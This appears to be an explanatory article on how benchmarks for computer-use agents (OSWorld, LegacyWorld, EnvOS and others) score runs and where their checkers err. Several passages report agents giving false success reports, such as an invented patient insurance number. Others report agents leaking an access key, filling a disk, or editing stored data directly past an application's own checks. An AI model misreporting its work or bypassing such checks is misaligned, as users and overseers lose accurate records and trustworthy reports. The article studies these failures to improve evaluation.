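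The problems included ambiguous instructions, overly strict document comparisons and set-up steps that ran before an application had loaded, but changes to websites were a major category. Some website changes affected the checks. Apple changed the URL parameters of its product comparison page, and Chrome changed the addresses of its settings pages. Other changes affected the tasks. Speedtest.net removed a button for exporting results, which one task required. The car-hire company Budget began asking visitors to prove they were human, NBA.com blocked some regions, and several sites refused automated visitors altogether. Booking tasks also expired as their dates passed or venues became unavailable.

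The team mostly changed the checkers and left the tasks alone, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. It updated some of the functions that read web pages for the current layout, which will work until the next redesign, and intended other fixes to last longer.

One approach was to check fields in the page's address instead of the page's structure. If a hotel search leads to an address ending in `?checkin=2026-12-11&adults=2`, the checker can read the date and number of guests from it, even after a redesign of the page. But the address records what the agent asked for, which may differ from what the site returned. The page at the right address could be an error message or a CAPTCHA. Some sites also leave filters and sorting out of the address.

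The team also added a function that compares URLs approximately, but it is hard to decide which differences to ignore. Ignoring everything after the question mark would make a search for one adult match a search for two. A checker that requires too much, on the other hand, can reject correct results. In a car-hire task that Epoch AI examined, the instruction gives only the dates, but the checker also requires the pick-up and return times to be noon.

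The team added a field called `possibility_of_env_change` to tasks that still depended on something outside the benchmark's control. It rates how likely the environment is to change. OSWorld's documentation gives the example of saving a blog post as a PDF, which is rated "medium". The checker makes its reference answer from the live page, so the check can still work after the post is edited, but the task fails if the page disappears. The rating doesn't affect the verdict, but researchers can use it to decide which failures to inspect by hand or which tasks to report separately.

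When sites blocked agents, the team routed traffic through other addresses or used a different site, for example replacing the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek. It also extended the booking period in some tasks from four months to more than eight, which postpones the problem.

OSWorld remained unstable after the repair. Epoch AI found that about 10% of the tasks still relied on live internet data, and that the maintainers had changed a further 10% of the instructions since July 2025. XLANG Lab says it altered task descriptions only when absolutely necessary, but Epoch AI says the update changed most of them. Either way, correcting a faulty check can raise an agent's score even if the agent hasn't changed, so results from before and after the repair are not directly comparable.

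### Freezing the interface

Benchmark designers can prevent much of this drift by controlling the software. OSWorld's original virtual machine contains LibreOffice 7.3.7.2 and Thunderbird 115.6.0, so the desktop programs look the same in every run. Designers can control websites by hosting copies, as WebArena and now OSWorld 2.0 do. Miyai and colleagues built their 532 tasks on four of WebArena's sites because many tasks involve collecting large amounts of information, and product listings and review counts on real sites change too often for a fixed answer. They still think general navigation needs testing on real websites.

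Freezing a site doesn't correct mistakes that were already in the tasks. Miyai and colleagues estimate that about 20% of WebArena's tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors.

Freezing the interface also makes the test less realistic. People use current software, and an agent that copes with one version of a site may struggle with another. In TimeWarp, Qwen-3 VL 8B completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of the tasks, depending on the version of the sites, when it worked from screenshots with numbered elements, and between 20.4% and 27.8% when it read the HTML. A benchmark with only one version would not have shown this variation. Building six versions restores some realism, but Ishmam and Marino estimate that it costs about six times as much per site. The extra versions also can't reproduce changes that nobody planned, such as a new robot test.

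### Scoring the answer instead of the page

TimeWarp's checker compares the message the agent sends at the end of each task with a reference answer, and doesn't read the page. It uses no selectors that a redesign could break, so the same 231 goals and answers work on all six versions, which gives 1,386 tasks. Fixed rules check the answers to 229 of the goals. They ignore capitalization and accents, treat "thirteen" as 13, and don't accept "10" just because the digits occur in "100". A language model judges the other two, which require a subjective comparison.

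Ishmam and Marino report that the rules agreed with a judge model, GPT-5.1, in 99.87% of the runs they collected to train other agents. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the judge had passed 757 of 768 training runs, so a rule that accepted every answer would have agreed with it at least 98.6% of the time. Their other tests are more informative about false positives, because each rule had to reject three plausible wrong answers to its own question and the correct answers to other questions.

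Scoring the agent's answer suits tasks that ask for information. TimeWarp extends this method to shopping by requiring the agent to report a confirmation code that it receives after each order. The website calculates the code from the product and the chosen option, so an order for the wrong item produces the wrong code. An agent that placed the right order twice would presumably still pass, because both orders would have the same code. The method also requires the benchmark to control the shop, since it can't usually predict a real shop's order numbers.

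Reference answers for tasks on live websites go out of date. Miyai and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. WebWalker, a benchmark of questions about real websites, depends on volunteers to submit corrections. GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, restricts some questions to sources from a fixed period, such as January to May 2018, which rules out questions about anything current.

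A correct answer also doesn't prove that the agent found it on the page. One TimeWarp question is whether a Wii U microphone works with the older Wii console, and an agent that guessed would be right about half the time. For a task such as switching off Bluetooth, the agent's message only claims that the task is done, so the checker has to examine the machine.

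## Checking the files and database records left behind

Output matching evaluates a run by what it leaves on the machine or server, such as an edited spreadsheet, a changed settings file or a new database row. The checker compares this output with a reference answer or tests a few of its properties, for example whether the top row of a sheet is frozen.

### Why designers check results

Xie and colleagues chose this approach for most of OSWorld so that an agent could reach a correct result by any method. One task asks the agent to install an extension in the code editor VS Code. The agent can use the editor's menus or type `code --install-extension` in a terminal, with the same result. Epoch AI estimates that a terminal is enough for about 15% of OSWorld's tasks, and that scripts can replace much of the intended mouse work in another 30%. A pass therefore doesn't show whether the agent can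 operate a graphical interface.

A file can also show whether a task was done correctly when the screen doesn't make this clear. One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* requires a Morph, an animation that turns the objects on one slide into those on the next. GPT-5.5 made a series of rendered frames instead, and Claude Opus 4.7 ended up with approximate picture objects. Either might look about right during a slideshow, but the presentation file would show that the Morph was missing.

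Most of OSWorld's office tasks require a small revision to a document. The checker opens the finished file with a software library, such as openpyxl for spreadsheets. If the library doesn't support the property it needs to check, the checker reads the XML inside the file directly. For tasks that change a program's settings, it can often read a configuration file, as it does for the image editor GIMP.

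### Evidence that is unreadable or missing

These checks work only if the evidence is in a file that the checker can read. Yan and colleagues point out that an application may encrypt its data, use a proprietary format or never write the information to disk.

The email program Thunderbird encrypts some of the account information it stores. Xie and colleagues decrypted it with the open-source tool Firefox Decrypt, which they could do because they had created the test account themselves. This would not work if the key were on a server that the test designers couldn't access.

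AutoCAD, a design program, saves drawings in DWG, a proprietary format for which its maker, Autodesk, does not publish a full specification. A checker therefore needs Autodesk's own software or a third-party library built by reverse engineering the format, and a gap in that library could look like a mistake by the agent. Benchmark designers can ask for an export in an open format, but exporting adds a step to the task and may lose information. They can also avoid software with proprietary formats. OSWorld uses mostly open-source applications, partly because they are easier to check, and its successor includes the open-source design program FreeCAD. Choosing such applications makes the verdicts more reliable but leaves out much of the software that professionals use.

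Some information exists only in memory, such as whether the media player VLC is paused, or the chain of function calls in a stopped debugger. OSWorld's designers built ways to get such information from running programs:

- They open a remote debugging port in Chrome, a connection through which another program can inspect and control the browser. Playwright, a browser automation library, connects to it from outside the virtual machine.
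- They open a similar port for VLC and query the player through its web interface.
- They wrote an extension for VS Code and installed it on the virtual machine. The checker calls a command in the extension to get information about the editor's internal state.

These workarounds need setup before the run. If an agent closes Chrome and restarts it without the debugging port, the checker may have nothing to connect to. The workarounds also read the program's state only when the checker queries it, while a hook reports an event as it happens.

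A readable file can still lack the value the checker needs. A spreadsheet file stores each formula and, separately, the result from the last time a spreadsheet program calculated it. The openpyxl library can write a formula but can't calculate it. If an agent uses a script to put `=SUM(B2:B4)` in a cell and never opens the file in LibreOffice, the file has no stored result for that cell, and a checker that reads only results will find it empty. A person who opened the file would see the right total. This could happen in practice, since Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl during an OSWorld task. Opening and resaving the file before the check would fix the problem.

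### Several correct answers

A complete, readable file may be correct and still differ from the reference answer. XLANG Lab found many such cases when it repaired OSWorld.

One task was to join two CSV files, which are plain-text tables with one row per line. Suppose each has a header row and three rows of data. The joined file has seven lines if the agent keeps one header and eight if it keeps both. The instruction didn't specify what to do with the headers, so the repaired benchmark gives full marks for any valid way of joining the files.

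Another task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which had an empty line between them. A user who formats the paragraphs one at a time leaves the empty line unchanged, while a user who selects both together changes it too. XLANG Lab decided that both results were correct. A word processor stores an empty line as a paragraph, so a checker that took the first two paragraphs in the file would check the empty line and miss the second paragraph of text.

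The spreadsheet formulas `=SUM(B2:B4)` and `=B2+B3+B4` give the same total, but a checker that compares formulas as text will reject one of them. A checker that compares results accepts both, but it also accepts a total that the agent calculated elsewhere and typed in. Suppose the three cells contain 10, 20 and 30, and the agent types 60. That total becomes wrong if someone changes the 10 to 15. If the user wants a total that updates, the checker can make that change itself, recalculate and check whether the total becomes 65.

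Sometimes an instruction has two meanings, and the reference answer fits only one. In one OSWorld task, the agent must align the first text box on each of three slides: right on one, centre on another and left on the third. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the wording was clear enough. The reference answer aligns the text, which the file stores separately from the box's position, so an agent that moved the boxes would fail.

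The designers can also miss a solution. They marked a request to customise the background in VS Code as impossible, but some agents found an extension that could do it.

### Tolerant comparison

Adding more reference answers works when there are only a few correct results. For other tasks, XLANG Lab made the comparisons more tolerant. Some checks now ignore currency signs, accept a range of colours or convert between units of length. Comparisons of Word documents can return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail.

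For images of PDF pages, the team used perceptual hashing, which reduces a picture to a short code that barely changes when the picture changes slightly. In one common version, the program shrinks the page to an 8 × 8 grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average. Slight differences in fonts or margins therefore have little effect on the code. But each square covers about 26 × 37 millimetres of an A4 page, so changing £50 to £80 in ordinary type would probably leave the code the same. The method is suitable for checking layout, but checking an invoice also requires reading the text.

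A checker's result also depends on how it combines partial scores. The original checker for EPUB electronic books multiplied the scores of the parts, and the repaired one averages them. If a book has five parts that each score 0.9, the product is 0.59 and the average is 0.9. The average is fairer here, because multiplication turns small differences into a large penalty. But if four parts are perfect and the fifth is missing, the product is 0 and the average is 0.8, which is probably too generous.

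The same trade-off affects almost any attempt to loosen a rule. A false negative is a result that would satisfy the user but fails the check, and a false positive is one that passes but would not satisfy the user. Loosening a rule makes the checker accept more results, which can fix some false negatives but never removes a false positive. It also creates new false positives if any of the newly accepted results are wrong. A second reference answer adds only one accepted result, so it does no harm if that answer is correct. Lowering a similarity threshold adds everything close to the reference answer, including near misses.

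Two tasks that Epoch AI reviewed show opposite errors. The car-hire check requires a noon pick-up that the task doesn't state, which makes *A* too small. In the other task, a spreadsheet is open at 260% zoom, and the user says the cells are too big and wants to zoom out "a little bit". The checker accepts any reduction, which makes *A* too large. The reviewers found that one click on the zoom bar could reduce the zoom to 10%, which would pass even though the cells would be too small to use.

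The car-hire check is easy to correct because the noon requirement has no basis in the instruction. The zoom check is harder because "a little bit" has no exact limit. A rule that accepted zoom levels from 100% to 240% would exclude the absurd cases but also reject 95%, which many users would be happy with.

A looser rule can also change the score a lot without making the verdicts more accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 runs are correct:

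| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs that fail | 9 | 2 |
| Incorrect runs that pass | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong verdicts | 10 | 10 |
| Published score | 52% | 66% |

Both rules make ten mistakes, but the scores are 14 points apart. A rise in scores after a repair therefore does not by itself show that the checks have improved.

Another option is to make the instruction more specific, which shrinks *C* until it fits the rule. XLANG Lab did this for some tasks by adding file names, formats or exact quantities. This makes the verdicts more reliable, but the agent no longer has to interpret an imprecise request, as it must when working for real users.

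Adding a tolerance doesn't fix a check whose reference answer is wrong. In one task, the agent has to calculate a typical price from a table. The reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. A tolerance of 1.4% would accept the correct answer, but also the wrong one and every value in between.

### Unwanted changes and half-finished work

A checker misses damage that doesn't show up in the evidence it collects, such as the deleted bookmarks in the cookie example. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that OSWorld's checks do little to catch unnecessary damage, and say they found no efficient way to detect side effects across a whole computer.

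*OSWORLD 2.0* gives two examples. An agent uploaded a project to the code-hosting service GitLab, as instructed, but included a file containing a secret access key. Another agent had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and filled the disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing task. The benchmark has eight checks for such problems, including damaged documents, leaked credentials and changed permissions. These checks cover only some of the tasks, and the benchmark reports their findings separately from the main score, so a run could get full marks for the upload despite leaking the key.

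A checker can also pass a task that was only half finished. Suppose an agent has to move a dental appointment from Tuesday to Thursday. It creates the Thursday appointment, but the program freezes before the agent can delete the Tuesday one. A checker that looks only for a Thursday appointment passes the run, although the patient now has two appointments.

Database designers call an operation atomic if it either completes in full or changes nothing. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to computer-use agents. Its 28 tasks use Windows programs, including medical record systems and dental practice software. Each run starts in a fresh virtual machine and gives the agent up to 15 minutes. The benchmark takes a snapshot of selected files, database records and application state before and after the agent works, and the checker compares the two.

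Let *D* be the set of changes, *R* the changes that the task requires and *P* any others that the designers permit, such as an updated timestamp. A successful run must satisfy *R* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *R* ∪ *P*, which means that it makes every required change and no others except those permitted. The dental example fails because the deletion in *R* is missing from *D*. If the snapshots cover the place where a leaked key ended up, the run fails because the leak is in *D* but in neither *R* nor *P*. If the agent gives up or runs out of time, the state is normally acceptable only if nothing in the snapshots has changed.

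The designers have to choose *P* carefully. If they leave out a harmless log entry that the program writes every time, every correct run will fail. If they permit too much, the check will miss real damage.

Reintjes and colleagues combine the state of the machine with the agent's own report, which gives four possible outcomes. These are the numbers of tasks for each model when it had step-by-step instructions written by experts:

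| Model | Completed correctly | Not completed, no damage | Reported success, but result invalid | Not completed, invalid changes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail score would treat the second and fourth columns alike, although only the fourth involves records that someone has to repair. Kimi K2.5 reported success 20 times, and eight of those reports were wrong. In one run on the dental software, an agent reported that it had added a new patient and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A checker that looked only for the patient's name would have passed the run.

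Reintjes and colleagues also report atomicity, the share of runs that end in an acceptable state. GPT-5.4 scores 100% despite completing only one of 28 tasks, and an agent that did nothing would score the same. Atomicity is therefore not very informative without the completion rate.

Each figure in the table comes from one run per task, so small differences between models mean little. The invalid results include wrong answers to look-up questions, which don't damage any records, so the table overstates how often agents left bad data behind. The snapshots cover only what the designers chose to monitor. Seventeen of the tasks are meant to change something, but only four of those rely mainly on comparing database records. For one of the others, the main check is that an exported PDF exists, which is little evidence that its contents are correct.

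### Credit for an earlier run's work

A checker can also credit an agent for something that was already there when it started. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, found this in VisualWebArena while testing different ways of showing web pages to agents. One of the benchmark's websites is a self-hosted imitation of Reddit, and for nine tasks the checker looks at the user's forum subscriptions. The setting that should reset the site between tasks does nothing there, so a subscription made in one run is still present when a later run has to make the same one.

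Wei and colleagues found that in six of the 37 successes on these tasks, the agent had never visited the required forum. Three of the six were the only successes on these tasks by a small model, Gemma-3-4B, when it read pages through the accessibility tree. Removing all six reduced that model's apparent advantage with the accessibility tree over annotated screenshots from 2.96 to 1.48 percentage points, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

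The same test found no such cases among 37 successes on the related benchmark WebArena, but it can miss some. In one run, the agent opened the right forum, saw an "Unsubscribe" button left by an earlier run and stopped. The test counted this as a genuine success because the agent had visited the forum. Stopping was arguably right, since the user was already subscribed, but the pass doesn't show that the agent could have subscribed.

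A faulty rule can also pass an agent that did nothing, even without any leftover state. Wei and colleagues excluded one such task, whose checker confirmed only that three forums were absent from the sidebar and did not check for the subscription the user wanted.

Designers could catch two problems by running the checker once before the agent starts. If the check already passes, either the machine is not in its proper starting state or the rule is too weak. They would have to exempt tasks in which doing nothing is correct. Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot also removes leftover files and settings, but it does not undo changes the agent made to an account on a website outside the machine.

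### How OSWorld 2.0 scores its tasks

OSWorld 2.0 was designed to avoid many of these problems. It provides 31 web services, built or hosted for its tasks, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and an online bank. The imitations have different names so that an agent doesn't confuse, for example, MailHub with the real Gmail. Each service stores its data as JSON, a structured text format. Before a run, the set-up writes the starting data, and afterwards the checker reads the final data and any files the agent uploaded. The checker doesn't have to handle encryption or unknown formats, because the designers chose how to store everything. The services also keep each user's data separate, so simultaneous runs don't affect one another, and the set-up can reset the data and uploads together.

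A task has 27.25 checkpoints on average, each covering part of the final state. For an expense claim, separate checkpoints might test the amount, the account code and the attached receipts. The checker applies them all at the end, in no fixed order, so an agent can do the work in any sequence. A partial score separates a nearly complete claim from an empty one, which a single pass-or-fail check can't do.

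Checkpoints of this kind can give an agent credit for doing nothing if they also guard against damage. For example, "The other claims are unchanged" is already true before the agent starts. One solution is to count that checkpoint only after the agent has made some of the required changes. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a review of whether the checkpoints reward meaningful progress, but it doesn't describe a specific rule for this case.

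Ordinary program checks decide most of the score. Judge models account for 11.53% of it overall and at most half on any one task. They handle questions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an email is appropriate or an edited image looks as the user asked. The judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions rather than giving an overall mark. Before accepting a set of questions, the designers tested it on correct results and on wrong results that could easily be mistaken for correct ones.

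Each task also went through three rounds of testing. A coding agent wrote tests for the scoring rules, two people did the whole task themselves, and then several leading AI agents attempted it. The designers used these attempts to look for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route and the checker tests only the places along the way, a driving route could pass. They also looked for correct work that lost marks, often because of harmless formatting differences. When they could describe the range of correct results, they made the comparison more tolerant or used a judge model. Otherwise they made the instruction more specific or removed the task. This probably makes the verdicts more reliable, but it also leaves the benchmark with fewer open-ended tasks than people meet at work.

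GPT-5.5 labeled what happened in each run, and people then reviewed the labels. One label covers failures that may involve a mismatch between the state the agent intended or could see and the state the benchmark recorded. It applied to 46 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 108 runs and 33 of MiniMax M3's. The label also covers expired sessions and missing files, so these counts don't show how many verdicts were wrong, but they suggest that failures on this benchmark often need a closer look.

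A checker that reads stored data also has to deal with agents that edit the data directly. GPT-5.5 edited an application's internal state directly in six tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in one. For a spreadsheet on the user's own computer, editing the file with a script is usually fine. On a bank's website, a direct edit could bypass the checks that the bank applies to a payment, and the stored record might look the same either way. Task designers have to decide whether to allow direct edits. If they ban them, the checker needs evidence of the agent's actions, as it does for any banned method.

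## Checks that run only when the agent says it has finished

Most checkers examine the machine once, after the agent says it has finished or when the run reaches its step limit. OSWorld (Xie et al.) scores the state at the last step, so an agent that reaches the limit without issuing DONE can still pass if it has done the task.

In other benchmarks, the way a run ends can affect the verdict. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks taken from WebArena. In one run, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport, and it had the answer by the fourth step. It then tried to end the run with badly formatted commands, and the log recorded an execution error even though the agent eventually stopped correctly. In another run, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but claimed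 to have finished before running the report, so the failing verdict was right.

The checker runs when the agent says it has finished, but the evidence may be complete earlier, later or never. If *s*ₜ is the state of the machine at time *t*, a single check at time *c* returns *m*(*g*(*s*_c), *e*), where *g* extracts the evidence from the state and *m* compares it with the right answer *e*. The check uses only the state at *c*, so it can give the wrong result if the decisive state has already passed, if the result has not arrived yet, or if something has undone it. The run may also have begun in the wrong state, or the right answer may have changed during the run.

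### A state that has already passed

Yan and colleagues give the example of an agent debugging a program in VS Code. The agent sets a breakpoint, a mark on a line of code where the program should pause for inspection. Nobody can predict exactly when the program will reach that line, because that depends on its data and the branches it takes. During the pause, the values of the variables and the call stack (the list of functions the program is partway through) normally exist only in memory.

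Suppose a user wants to know whether a program ever reaches the code that applies a discount:

| Time | What happens | What a check at that moment would find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent starts the program in the debugger | A running program |
| 14.2 s | The program pauses at the breakpoint | The right line, call stack and variables |
| 14.9 s | The agent has read the call stack and lets the program continue | A running program |
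| 16 s | The program ends | No program |
| 20 s | The agent issues DONE and the check runs | No program |

The agent did everything right, but only a check between 14.2 and 14.9 seconds could confirm it. A later screenshot might still show the breakpoint's red dot beside the line, which would prove that the agent set the breakpoint but not that the program reached it.

Checks at regular intervals can miss a short pause. If the checks are Δ seconds apart, the chance of catching a pause of *d* seconds is *d*/Δ, or 100% if *d* is at least Δ. Checks every 5 seconds have a 14% chance of catching a 0.7-second pause. They would always catch an agent that works through the screen and leaves the program paused for ten seconds, as it might while it takes a screenshot and chooses its next click. The checks would therefore fail fast agents more often than slow ones, and agents that call the debugger's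 functions directly are likely to be fast.

The designers can rewrite the task so that the evidence lasts. They could tell the agent to leave the program paused, which works if the checker can query the debugger, or to write a variable's value to a file. The file is easier to check, but the agent could get the value by adding a print statement instead of using the debugger. Yan and colleagues instead use a hook, which reports the pause as it happens.

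### A result that has not been written yet

An edited document exists only in memory until somebody saves it. Many OSWorld tasks handle this by saving the document during post-processing. In one task, the agent has to use tab stops to put the first three words of each sentence on the left and the rest on the right. After the run, the checker does the following:

1. It brings the document's window to the front and waits half a second.
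2. It presses Ctrl+S and waits another half second.
3. It copies the saved file from the virtual machine and examines the tab stops.

OSWorld's documentation lists the same operations (activating a window, pressing Ctrl+S and pausing) as standard parts of a task file.

This means an agent that forgot to save can still pass. That is reasonable here, because the user asked only for a layout and would come back to find the right document open. The checker does more in an image-editing task where the user wants more contrast in a picture. After the run, it opens the export window in GIMP, types a file name, presses Enter and waits for the new file, so the agent doesn't have to save or export anything.

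Other tasks require the agent to save the file itself. When the user asks for a web page as a PDF on the desktop, OSWorld's task file has no step that saves the file for the agent, so an agent that stops with the print window open will fail. That is also reasonable, since the user asked for a saved file. But because tasks differ in this way, an OSWorld score doesn't show how reliably an agent saves its work. Some agents that passed would have left a user with unsaved changes, which a crash or power cut could destroy.

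According to OSWorld's *Server setup*, the test machine needs certain auto-save features switched off. Presumably this prevents a background save from changing the evidence at an unpredictable moment. It also means that waiting longer would not save the document.

The saving step can fail too. Ctrl+S goes to whichever window is in front, which may be a dialog box the agent left open. If the agent edited the file with a script while an older version was open in LibreOffice with unsaved changes, saving could overwrite the script's work or bring up a warning that nobody answers. Half a second may also be too short on a slow machine. XLANG Lab repeatedly adjusted such delays for different sizes of cloud machine, and described "seemingly absurd situations" in which results varied with the machine's performance. A safer check would wait until LibreOffice reports no unsaved changes, and count the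 run as a checker fault if that doesn't happen within a time limit.

Some results take much longer than a save. Suppose the agent has to export a video:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent starts the export |
| 0:20 | The agent issues DONE |
| 0:21 | The checker finds an incomplete file and fails the run |
| 3:00 | The export finishes |

The user would have got the video without further help, but the task was not finished when the agent said it was. If the screen shows a progress bar, it is fair to expect the agent to wait, and OSWorld has a WAIT action for this purpose. Synchronisation is a harder case because a note-taking program may show a note as saved while it is still sending the text to a server. The agent then has no visible reason to wait, so a checker that reads the server should allow for the delay.

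### Work that was done and then undone

An agent can finish a task, carry on and spoil the result. A single check at the end can't distinguish this from a task that the agent never completed. Gan and colleagues separate the two by measuring progress after every action. They divide a task into *m* subgoals and let *z*ₖ,ₜ be 1 if the evidence shows that subgoal *k* holds after step *t*, and 0 otherwise. Progress is the average:

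*P*(*t*) = (*z*₁,ₜ + *z*₂,ₜ + … + *z*ₘ,ₜ) / *m*

The completion step, τ, is the first step at which *P*(*t*) = 1. Suppose the agent has to set a product's price to £12, set its stock to 40 and publish it in an online shop:

| Step | Action | Price right | Stock right | Published | *P*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the product's page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Saves the new price | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
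| 3 | Saves the new stock level | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 4 | Publishes the product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Scrolls down to check its work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Clicks a switch that hides the product | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 7 | Stops | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

Here τ = 4, but the final check measures only the progress at step 7, which is 2/3. Gan and colleagues also record attained progress, the highest value of *P* so far, which stays at 1 from step 4 onwards. A third measure, overrun, counts the actions after completion, excluding one that the agent needs to give its final answer or stop. The overrun in this run is two.

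If a run reaches *P* = 1 and still fails, a reviewer checks whether the completed state lasted and whether the agent gave any answer the task required. If both are true, the automatic verdict was probably a false negative. Otherwise, the agent completed the task but didn't finish the run properly. In the shop example, the verdict is correct because the user is left with a hidden product. The verdict would be less fair if the website, rather than the agent, had hidden the product, for example because another process restored old data.

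This fault seems to have been rare in the audit. After reviewers corrected the false negatives, GPT-5.5 still failed 102 of the 165 tasks in its best setting. Gan and colleagues could analyse 40 of the failures that used all 25 steps, and none of those reached *P* = 1. Their highest verified progress averaged 56.2%, and eight reached at least 80%. Of all 102 failures, at most one was attributed mainly to the agent reaching the required state but then losing it or failing to stop properly.

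The 40 runs weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, finding zero cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The reviewers also counted a task as incomplete when evidence was missing or ambiguous, so they may have overlooked some completions. Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to spoil its work. If each extra action had an independent 1% chance of undoing a finished result, the result would survive 20 more actions only 82% of the time.

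The agent's own notes are an unreliable measure of progress. In seven of the failed runs, the agent reported 100% completion in its notes. Gan and colleagues therefore used the notes to find steps to inspect, but relied on page states, screenshots and the effects of actions to decide whether a subgoal had been met.

### A run that started in the wrong state

The fault can also occur before the agent has done anything. XLANG Lab describes an OSWorld task in which the user wants a screenshot copied "to where my cursor is located". The set-up opens a document in LibreOffice Writer and presses the down arrow eight times, with a hundredth of a second between presses, to move the cursor from the first line to the ninth. This works only if Writer has finished loading:

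| Stage | Writer loads in time | Writer loads late |
|---|---|---|
| The set-up opens the document | Writer is ready | Writer is still loading |
| The set-up presses the down arrow eight times | The cursor moves to line 9 | The document doesn't receive the presses |
| The agent starts work | The cursor is on line 9 | The cursor is on line 1 |
| The agent inserts the picture at the cursor | The picture is on line 9 | The picture is on line 1 |
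| The checker expects the picture on line 9 | Pass | Fail |

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The agent in the right-hand column did exactly what the user asked, and its trajectory would look normal to a reviewer who didn't know where the cursor was supposed to start.

Slow cloud machines made such races more likely. The first launch of LibreOffice could take a minute, because the machine fetched parts of its disk image only when it needed them. XLANG Lab halved the image to 25 gigabytes and adjusted the disk settings. It also changed the function that opens files so that the set-up waits for that function to finish.

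A faulty start can also produce a false positive, as when the set-up for the cookie task leaves no cookies to delete. Designers can guard against both errors by checking the starting conditions just before the agent takes over, such as whether the cursor is on line 9 or the cookies exist. If a check fails, designers should repeat the set-up instead of scoring the run.

### A right answer that changed during the run

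This fault can occur when OSWorld looks up live values that change, such as citation counts. Suppose the agent reads that a paper has 1,204 citations, enters this number in a spreadsheet and finishes five minutes later. If the paper has gained a citation by then, the checker compares the answer with 1,205 and fails the run. The answer was right when the agent read the page, and few users would mind the difference.

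The change matters more when the agent acts on the old value. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built a test of this with a simulated workplace that includes email, a calendar and a booking website for a clinic. The agent has to find and book a suitable appointment, and each run goes as follows:

1. The website shows the agent where a clinic session will take place.
2. The agent opens the booking form. This request triggers a change to the session's location in the database, with no announcement.
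3. The agent reaches the confirmation page, which shows different information in each version of the experiment.
4. The agent confirms a booking, and the checker scores it against the new location.

The page with the session's details stays available, so the agent can always look again. Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings in three versions, with a limit of 48 actions:

| Extra information on the confirmation page | Successful runs |
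|---|---|
| None | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the session, with a link to its details | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the new location | 15 of 16 |

Thirteen bookings succeeded with the new location but failed with only the reminder, and none did the reverse. If the new location made no difference, the probability of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002. Correcting for the 12 statistical tests in the paper raises this to 0.003. The reminder alone had no clear effect, and the agent followed the reminder's link in only one of the 16 runs.

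Nobody had told Opus 5 about the change, so this doesn't mean that it ignored information it had. Showing it the new location also saved it the actions needed to look again, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of needing fewer actions. Because every version included the change, the results don't show how much the change itself reduced success.

A second experiment, on insurance claims, gave a very different result. The agent reads a policy, the reimbursement limit changes, and the agent then has to approve the right amount. Opus 5 succeeded in all ten runs without any extra information and looked up the policy again after the change every time, so the clinic result does not mean that it never rechecks information. The task instruction mentions the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted Opus 5 to check. Claude Sonnet 5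 succeeded in one of ten runs without extra information and in nine of ten when the approval page showed the current policy, although that difference was no longer significant after correcting for all 12 tests.

### Scoring the decision when the agent makes it

Kadu and colleagues judge the agent's work against the application's state at the moment of commitment, when the agent confirms the booking or approves the claim. The insurance task shows why this matters. The correct amount is the smaller of two numbers, the current limit and the claim minus the deductible (the part that the customer pays). Suppose the claim is for £900 and the deductible is £100:

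| Time | What happens | Limit | Correct amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the policy | £1,000 | £800 |
| 10:02 | The limit changes | £600 | £600 |
| 10:05 | The agent rereads the policy and approves £600 | £600 | £600 |
| 10:09 | The limit changes again | £700 | £700 |
| 10:10 | The check runs | £700 | £700 |

A reference answer stored before the run would be £800, and one calculated during the check would be £700. With either answer, the check would fail an agent that approved the right amount. EnvOS changes the limit only once, so the 10:09 change wouldn't occur there, but it could easily happen in a working office.

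The size of the change also matters. If the limit fell from £1,000 to £900, the correct amount would still be £800, and an agent that never rechecked the policy would pass. Kadu and colleagues therefore ran simple scripts on the generated tasks before testing any model. Some scripts completed the task properly, to show that it was possible, and others had a deliberate weakness that the task was meant to expose.

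After each run, EnvOS checks whether the test worked before it checks the agent's result. The agent must have received the old value before the change, and the change must have happened once, at the intended request. The model must also have received any information meant for the confirmation page. EnvOS logs the page the website sent separately from the observation the model received, because a page can be lost between the two.

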